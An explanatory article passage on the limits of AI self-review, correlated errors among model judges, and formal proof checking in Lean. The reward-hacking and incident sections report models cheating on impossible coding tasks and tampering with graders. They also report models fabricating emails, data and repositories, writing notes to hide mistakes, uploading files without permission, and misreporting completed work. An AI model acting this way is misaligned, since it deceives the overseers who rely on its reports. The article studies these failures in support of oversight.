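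The remedy is to test a self-monitor on actions it has just taken, in the format it will use in deployment. Even this might not reflect how it performs in long sessions, because the experiments used short, simple conversations and not agents that run for hours and compress their own history.

A fresh conversation is easy to arrange and mostly avoids self-attribution bias, but it does much less about mistakes that come from the model itself. The AUROC of 0.99 is unusually good. In the medical-image experiments, the models favoured their own wrong answers even in a new conversation with the author hidden. Song also found little change from a fresh start. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. It found about 28% of them per review in the conversation where it had written the work, and 27% in a new one. The errors it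 found in the two settings overlapped about as much as those from two reviews in the same setting. The fresh reviewer did not see the original request, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

### Two checkers that miss the same faults

The usual answer to a shared blind spot is a second model. How much it helps depends on whether the two models miss the same faults. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share $p$ of all faults, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Both then miss a share

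$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.2$ this is $0.04 + 0.16r$. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular pair of models.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker is still worth having because it catches two fifths of the faults the first one missed. But a team that assumed the two checkers were independent would expect one fault in 25 to get past both, when the actual figure would be one in eight.

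The same reasoning applies to larger panels. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, the panel carries roughly as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent judges. As $k$ grows this approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges is worth more than two.

### How often different models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so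 did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

When two models are both wrong, checking suffers more if they give the same wrong answer, because a judge is likely to accept an answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

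In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges are more lenient toward models similar to themselves. They measured how much more often pairs of models made the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict, then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Scores rose with similarity, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%. Several leaderboards exclude a judge's own outputs, but this does not remove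 the bias.

Panels of judges are weaker than they look for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but the panel's overall score was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. A few of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since people disagree about many of these sentences. However, disagreement among the 100 people explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer breakdown.

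These models are now old, but newer ones do not seem more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known preferences. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six frontier judges in the study, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so using judges from different companies made almost no difference.

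Errors in the reference answers could explain part of this correlation. If the reference prefers the wrong response, three good judges will all be marked wrong on that pair. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers and found that the result barely changed, but their judges were much weaker and were wrong over a third of the time. For judges that are wrong on only 8% of pairs, a few bad reference answers would have a much larger effect. The true correlation among frontier models may therefore be lower than 0.56.

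Frontier judges' errors were far less correlated with those of small open models, at only 0.07. Part of that gap arises because two judges with very different error rates cannot have a high correlation. Suppose two frontier judges are each wrong 11% of the time, with a correlation of 0.42. They are then both wrong on about 5.3% of cases. If an open model that is wrong 34% of the time replaces one of them, and the correlation falls to 0.07, both are wrong on about 4.8%. The weaker reviewer therefore lets slightly fewer errors through, but it also disputes a large share of good work, and somebody has to settle those disputes.

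Companies could also choose reviewers by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much 38 models differ by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure on separate benchmarks as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). The relationship is consistent but weak, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

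Models may be more likely to share errors in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Cross-model review at work

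Developers already routinely use a second model to review work. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has an experimental critic called Rubber Duck, which always comes from a different model family than the agent doing the work. Since May 2026, a Claude model can review sessions run by a GPT model, and vice versa (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic comments on plans, code and tests but does not change files, and the main agent considers the comments and continues. The agent that wrote the code therefore still decides what to do with the advice.

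In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. On average, the improvement was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for older families.

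A reviewer from a different model family usually differs in ability too. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so it may have beaten the Claude pair only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The data are also limited. Song had to discard one set of Claude's reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and could not verify the remaining ones against raw output.

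*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors better by having Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs and their own. Each reviewer read a problem and a draft, then returned a final program without being able to run any code. Hidden tests then scored the final programs on 116 medium and hard problems.

| Author of the draft | Draft alone | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
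|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% pass | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% pass | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Using a different model as the reviewer did not always help. GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, but it improved its own drafts by 13 points. The most expensive arrangement, Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, cost about 44 cents per problem and passed slightly fewer tests than Claude working alone for 23 cents. These reviewers rewrote the code, so the broken programs show the danger of letting a weaker model edit good work. A reviewer that could only approve or reject would have done different damage, such as blocking sound patches.

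In proof-checking, too, a second model is not always a stricter judge than the model that wrote the solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for errors in their own and each other's mathematical solutions. All three caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, than in those by the other two. GPT-5 was also better at catching its own errors than Gemini's.

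*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code. Its main safeguard against missed defects is agreement among several agents, possibly built on different models. The paper concedes that models from the same family may miss the same defects in review that they introduce when writing code. The safeguard would be very strong if errors were independent, but on the current evidence, agreement among three frontier models is worth closer to one and a half independent opinions.

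### New information and a different method

A reviewer that has the same weights as the producer can still catch its mistakes if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Comparing several attempts at the same task exposes where they disagree. A reviewer given a finished answer can concentrate on one claim and look up the source or redo the calculation. The producer had the same tools, but nothing had directed it to that claim. A checklist built from past failures can point to a requirement that every attempt overlooked.

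The method matters because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Jin and colleagues point out that a solution to an equation can be tested by substituting it back in, whereas checking an answer about a medical image may mean finding the same abnormality again. A reviewer that has to solve the whole problem again will tend to repeat the first mistake. Lu and colleagues likewise found that checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics and least with factual questions, where a model needs the same knowledge to judge an answer as to give it.

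A fresh conversation is worth using because it takes little effort and removes the influence of the model's earlier answer, but the model keeps the same blind spots. A good enough reviewer from a different model family removes some of them, though probably fewer as the strongest models become more alike. New evidence and a different method have the best claim to independence of these options, because they can expose an error that both models would otherwise make.

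In the refund example, a new session or another company's model would still depend on the ambiguous bug report. With a payment record showing that the customer paid 40 for an item listed at 50, either one would have a reason to reject the patch, and so would the model that wrote it.

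## What happens when a model is rewarded for passing the check?

A self-check can fail because the agent repeats an honest mistake, such as misreading a bug report. A check can also fail because the agent has learned to pass it without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is a particular problem for self-certification because the agent that took the shortcut usually also writes the report on the work.

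### How shortcuts earn rewards

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is often a set of tests.

Suppose one test checks that a customer who paid 40 for an item listed at 50 gets 40 back. An agent that can't work out how the shop stores its discounts could add a line that returns 40 whenever the list price is 50. The test passes, and the grader gives this patch the same score as a real fix. On hard problems, this kind of shortcut can quickly take over. If an honest attempt passes 5% of the time and the shortcut passes 95% of the time, a model that tries the shortcut in only one attempt out of twenty gets half its rewards from it. Further training then makes the shortcut more common.

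Training can distort the agent's closing message in a similar way. If a person or a model judge scores that message without checking the work, "all tests pass" will probably get a higher score than "I couldn't find where the discount is stored". Over many rounds, the model learns to write messages that score well. It can learn to overstate its work without any intention to deceive, and the overstatement can be literally true, since all the tests do pass.

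Instructions can have a similar effect without any further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests and the company's reasons for releasing it, describes a test by an outside company, Andon Labs. The model ran a simulated vending-machine business under a prompt that made its bank balance after a year the only measure of success. Among other things, it gave customers false information about refunds. In one case, it had promised a customer $3.50 and then went back and forth in its reasoning over whether to pay, because "every dollar counts". Anthropic isn't certain how much the prompt contributed, but it advises developers to take more care with this model than with earlier ones when they tell it to maximise a narrow measure. "Keep going until all the tests pass" is arguably such an instruction.

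### Shortcuts in coding tests

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for reward hacking on two sets of coding problems. One set contained hard problems on which earlier models had often cheated, typically by writing code that handled only the test cases they could see. An automatic classifier checked the solutions for cheating, and hidden tests covered slightly different cases from the visible ones. A patch that returns 40 for every item listed at 50 would fail those tests.

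Anthropic had made the problems in the other set impossible to solve. The agent could keep trying until it gave up or cheated. Anthropic ran these problems once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that asked for a general solution and told the agent to say so if the task was infeasible or a test was wrong.

| Model | Solvable problems: cheating found by classifier / hidden tests | Impossible problems: cheating with minimal instructions | Impossible problems: cheating when told to report problems |
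|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% / 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% / 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 50% | 23% |

Opus 4.6 cheated on 0% of the solvable problems and 50% of the impossible ones. The zero may mainly reflect training that has removed familiar forms of cheating, because the solvable problems came from the same kind of material that Anthropic trains on. Developers sometimes hand out impossible tasks without knowing it, for example when a test contradicts the specification, so the impossible problems are less artificial than they may look. The only correct result for such a task is a report that it can't be done, and any certificate of success is false.

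Telling the agent to report problems more than halved Opus 4.6's cheating rate, a large effect for a few sentences of text. One plausible reason is that the prompt gives the agent an acceptable way to stop without passing. But the model still cheated on almost a quarter of the tasks.

Instructions worked less well when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic again made the tasks impossible, and Opus 4.6 often improvised a way to finish them even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from made-up information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a nonexistent code repository, it created the repository and an issue to tag. Checking only for a sent email or a tagged issue would have passed both.

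Later models have not eliminated the problem. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that collects results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists that model's reward hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% when it was instructed not to cheat. These were the lowest rates among the models compared. In two other cases, the model tampered with the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that the company extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing "still has limits".

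Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. Accepting every passed test as valid could therefore have overstated the model's ability about 25-fold.

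### Retrying until the check passes

An agent can also get bad work past a check without cheating, simply by trying again. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets a task right 20% of the time, and that its own check passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 first attempts, 18 are right and pass, 8 are wrong and pass, and 74 fail the check. The wrong share of the passes is

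$$\frac{0.08}{0.18+0.08}\approx 31\%.$$

If the agent stops there, the developer knows that 74 tasks are unfinished. If it retries each task until the check passes, which takes about four attempts on average, all 100 results are certified and about 31 are wrong. The check is as accurate as before, but the developer now accepts about 31 wrong results instead of 8 and no longer gets the 74 warnings.

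Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. Suppose instead that it is right 40% of the time on half the tasks and can't do the other half. The average is still 20%, and the first round still produces 18 right passes and 8 wrong ones. But when the agent retries until it passes, about 14% of the feasible tasks end up wrong, and so do all of the impossible ones, because they can only finish with a false pass. Overall, 57% of the certificates are false.

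Real agents also use the results of a failed check to revise their work. A failing test may point to a real bug, but it also gives the agent information about how to pass that particular test. In the repair experiments that Wu and colleagues audited, revising patches against the tests let more of them pass, but a larger share of the passing patches were bad. A developer can limit the damage by capping the number of attempts, recording how many the agent needed, and keeping a final test that the agent never sees.

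### Reports that overstate the work

A model can misreport a result without being under pressure to do so. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a maths problem and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model ignored the output and reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's researchers traced the internal signals behind the report and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this answer outweighed the tool's output when it wrote its reply. They found no sign that it had set out to deceive. However, signals associated with deception became active just after it wrote 491, which suggests that the model then registered the report as false.

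The reported number was correct in this case despite the error, but the same mechanism could make an agent that is confident in its refund patch report four passing tests when one has failed. It is a guess that this happens with test output, but teams can easily guard against it by taking the result directly from the program that runs the tests instead of from the agent's report.

Anthropic saw related behaviour when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4.6 occasionally declared a programming task complete because some tests had passed, or claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. The model was still changing during training, so these cases do not describe the released version.

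The evidence on overstated work in the released version is mixed. In conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much it had completed more often than Opus 4.5. But when Anthropic had both models write new replies in conversations where older Claude models had misbehaved, Opus 4.6 misrepresented this less often. The second method skips cases where the new model asks a question or uses a tool before it reaches the relevant point. Anthropic also had not fully validated the automatic judgements on some categories of misbehaviour, so it's unclear which result to believe.

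In a more direct test, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This improvement took only a few months. Mythos 5 was also more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it, which is harder for a reader to spot than a false claim that the tests passed.

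These low rates call for some caution. Digital Applied also reports that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, in coding settings with a high risk of grader hacking. A model that can tell when it is being tested might report more honestly in a test than at work. A model that is honest about its failures may also still not be honest about its doubts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, even though it was the company's best-scoring model at the time on its automated alignment audit.

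### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. All six involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin's *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to itself during training, which included instructions to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. OpenAI found that models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). Such notes could also undermine a later review, because a reviewer that starts from them may adopt the agent's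 instructions along with its facts.

Another model couldn't find the company earnings figures it needed to answer a question, so it made them up. In a third case, described in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026), a model solved a problem correctly with code, then put its own file on the internet without permission to meet a request to cite a web source. Hürriyet Daily News adds that the upload succeeded but the citation did not. A citation should let readers check a claim against something its author didn't write, but this one would have led them back to the model's own work. Checking only the answer would have found nothing wrong. In the remaining cases, models went beyond the access or instructions OpenAI had given them.

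In these individual cases, models fabricated data and planned to hide it during ordinary tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were insufficient internal controls and capabilities that had grown faster than the company expected.

Under the new framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. The scheme is voluntary, and Scripps News notes that no industry-wide standard exists. OpenAI therefore still decides which of its own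 failures become public, although it has committed to disclosing incidents that caused no harm.

### What an admission is worth

An agent's account of its own work can still be useful. Suppose an agent fails 20 of every 100 tasks and never reports a failure that did not happen. If it conceals failures at Sonnet 4.6's rate, it admits 7 and presents 13 as finished, so about 14% of the tasks it reports as done are bad. At Fable 5's rate, it admits 19 and presents 1 as finished, so about 1% are bad. In both cases its admissions are reliable, and the developer should not release the work it admits has failed.

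A model's admission of failure is strong evidence against its work, while the value of a clean report depends on how often the model admits its failures. Admissions are believable partly because they usually count against the model, so it has little to gain from a false one. If a company rewarded admissions generously without checking them, a model might learn to report shortcuts it hadn't taken.

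A clean report is weaker evidence because the work may be good, the agent may be hiding a shortcut, or it may have missed the problem. The agent that misread the refund request would report no problem even after honesty training, because it judges its patch correct. The test with the failing coding session measures only whether a model reports obvious failures.

Concealment is hard to measure because the most successful cases leave no trace. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR also credited OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. The Decoder quotes METR's warning that far fewer visible faults in future models could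 be more concerning, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

A team that reads only a model's summary of its work can miss shortcuts that appear in the model's written reasoning. Forkast describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries for users often omitted or played down shortcuts that the model had called cheating in its reasoning.

Teams can also waste the admissions they get. If a system reruns the task whenever the agent admits a problem and merges the patch whenever it doesn't, it will merge any failure the agent conceals, and each rerun gives the agent another chance to conceal one. This is the retry problem again, with the agent's own report as the check. An admission is more useful if it stops the process and reaches a person who can change the task, especially when the agent has correctly reported that the task is impossible.

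## When can a mechanical check be enough?

Whether an agent admits its failures matters only when the developer has to take its word for something. If the agent must instead hand over evidence that a simple, separate program can verify, the developer no longer needs to ask whether the agent is honest, biased or careless. For example, if a model merely asserts that 8,051 is not a prime number, the developer can trust the assertion only about as far as the model's track record justifies. If the model also gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them, even if the model is usually wrong.

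A check that never passes bad work removes most of the trouble with self-checks, because none of the accepted work is bad, however much bad work the producer submits. For example, a program that checks factors by multiplying them doesn't favor any writing style and shares no blind spots with a language model. Even a model trying to deceive it would have to produce correct factors. Retrying until the check passes wastes some computing time but does no other harm.

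### How a proof checker works

Few claims are as easy to verify as a factorisation, but mathematicians can put many proofs into a form that a machine can verify. In 2026, AI companies have mostly done this with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics as well as software. Somebody first writes a formal statement of the claim. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" becomes "for every natural number $n$ there is a prime number larger than $n$", and the word "prime" must itself be defined in Lean, usually by a shared library called Mathlib. A person, a language model or a search program then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of small steps, each applying a fixed rule of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the whole proof if any step breaks a rule.

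The kernel has to be correct, but the model that wrote the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel rechecks whatever the model produces. For instance, Claude helped write the Lean code for *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper on symmetries that certain theories of particle forces cannot have, and readers don't need to trust Claude to accept the proofs.

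Compiling is not quite enough, though, because Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and anyone can declare a new axiom. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on a hundred conjectures, lists the few ways to get unsound content into a Lean file: declared axioms, "sorry", a command that trusts the output of compiled code, and one that substitutes a different implementation for a definition. A reviewer who hasn't read the proof can run another command that prints every axiom the theorem ultimately rests on. A clean result contains only the three standard axioms.

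A model's opinion that a proof is correct does not provide the same assurance as a mechanical check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and a separate checking system called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review, although the main conclusions survived revision.

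OSVerify itself runs on language models. Its findings on the eleven preprints are credible because experts confirmed the errors. Confirming an error is much easier than confirming that a proof has none. If OSVerify had found nothing, readers could not have known whether a proof was sound or had a flaw too subtle for OSVerify to detect. Readers don't have that doubt when Lean's kernel accepts a proof.

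### What stays outside the check

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but it doesn't check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a model has to prove something hard about primes, and it states the theorem for "every prime number divisible by four". No such number exists, so Lean accepts a trivial proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* warns of files that compile although nothing can satisfy their hypotheses, and of theorems that are strictly weaker than the conjecture they stand for. Training that rewards accepted proofs would favour such statements, just as training that rewards passing tests favours code written for those particular tests. The obvious defence is to have someone else write the statement first and to bar the model from changing it.

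A theorem's name in a Lean file doesn't show what was proved, because the kernel ignores the ordinary meaning of names. In July 2025, Washburn (*New Member*) asked a Lean forum for feedback on 9,250 lines of code, described as having no placeholders and no added axioms. The final theorem was named for the existence of Yang–Mills theory and its mass gap, a famous pair of problems in mathematical physics. The mass gap problem was still open in November 2026. If the file compiles as described, the theorem must prove something other than what its name suggests.

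A formal proof can also state its assumptions openly. *Bridging Gaps with Tensor Networks* (2026) uses Lean to prove facts about the energy levels of chains of quantum magnets, and some of its theorems depend on numerical calculations. For one type of chain, Lean's kernel checks nine of the fifteen numbers needed at the ends of the chain, and the other six remain hypotheses. The paper lists such hypotheses beside each theorem, so a reader knows what still needs checking by other means. In physics, a proof also cannot establish whether nature satisfies the hypotheses.

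"Verified in Lean" does not always mean that the main result was verified. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) records how much of each mathematical result OpenAI published in October has a Lean proof. One result has no Lean proof, another has Lean proofs only for its supporting lemmas, and a third has them only for companion results.

The certificate may also be for a different proof than the one people read. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean formalisation of the same result, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) traces the differences line by line. At one point the written proof works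 with the fourth power of an auxiliary function, while the Lean proof takes out only the square. The Lean proof also does not use a published result that the written proof cites.

Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem stands, but a mathematician who borrows an intermediate step from the written paper can't rely on the Lean check for that step.

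### The Yang–Mills proof

All of these issues came up together in the autumn of 2026. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. An internal OpenAI model proved existence but not the mass gap.

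According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, the model produced a written proof on 9 September. OpenAI postponed the release because the work was so long and complex, and finished the Lean version on 16 October. When it announced the result on 26 October, it gave the material to five outside physicists, including the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code is about a million lines long and the written proof is 1,147 pages, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand".

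In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) could accept the result because they left the validity of the formal proof to the computer and examined whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced, which they treat as the hard question. In early November, Douglas and colleagues had described the work as checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with the informal treatment.

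The check found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them, but its million lines of proof would have been just as valid if it had failed.

An existence theorem is especially open to this problem because it states that some object has every property on a list, and if the list is too short, the wrong objects qualify. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already proved in Lean that the free bosonic field, a much simpler theory in which particles don't interact, satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theories. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true, but we would learn nothing from it about the nuclear forces. Someone who knows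 the physics has to notice which properties are missing from the list.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel cannot check who had an idea first. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The Navier–Stokes proof had already led to a similar dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it.

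Woit rejects the committee's conclusion. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written the day after the Lean code came out, he argues that the proof establishes only weak existence. Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations must have some limit, without showing enough about its properties. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official problem text by Jaffe and Witten, excludes weak existence unless further arguments establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit held to his view in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, after the committee reported its stronger tests.

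Woit's objection concerns what "existence" requires in a problem that two people wrote. No kernel can settle that, and the objection does not challenge the validity of the Lean proof. The committee has a strong claim to know what the problem requires, since Arthur Jaffe, one of the two, is a member. But OpenAI convened the committee, and its members kept the material private while they judged it, so outsiders could not test the announcement for two weeks. The five physicists conceded part of this criticism on 25 November. They still think a short hold before release is valuable, but wrote that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They released everything else they had from OpenAI, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of.

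### Putting a name to the result

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and a branch of complexity theory rested on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. Claude found a method that does. Before publishing *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* in October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand the algorithm, simplify it, strengthen it and extend it to other problems. Their version takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps.

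Claude also verified the paper's main results in Lean. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so shared blind spots are no objection to the proof, even though Claude seems to be marking its own work. Those blind spots could still affect the formal statement, which has to define what counts as a step of computation. It helps here that two specialists know what the theorem should be.

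The authors also judged the result's importance. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, if all else is equal, which is too little for anyone to adopt the algorithm. The result matters because it breaks an assumption that researchers had used to explain why many other problems seemed hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that the arguments linking those problems to 3SUM now give faster algorithms for them too. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed within the month.

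They take full responsibility for the paper, a broader commitment than the Yang–Mills committee made. The five physicists vouched for a theorem whose proof they don't fully understand. That may become normal, since a correct theorem is useful before anyone understands why it holds, but it gives other mathematicians less to build on. When Buckmaster and Alpöge used language models to prove that a simpler set of fluid equations breaks down, they had a Lean proof and a barely readable English explanation, as Scientific American reported. They started working through the steps so that others could follow them.

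### From proofs down to opinions

Programmers can prove properties of software in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent submits its refund function with a Lean proof that the refund always equals what the customer paid. An accepted proof covers every possible order, which no collection of tests can do. But if the agent based the statement to be proved on its misreading of the bug report, the kernel will also accept a valid proof that the function always refunds the list price.

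Most software has no such proof, and teams rely on weaker checks.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated property holds for every input, given the listed assumptions | Whether this is the property anyone wanted |
| Type check | The program never uses one kind of value where the rules demand another | Whether the program calculates the right thing |
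| Tests hidden from the agent | The code gave the expected result on those cases, and the agent did not tailor it to them | All other cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Tests the agent wrote | The code does what the agent expected in the cases it thought of | Whether the agent expected the right thing |
| Judgement of style or safety, with no test | A person or model who saw certain material approved | Whether the approval was correct |

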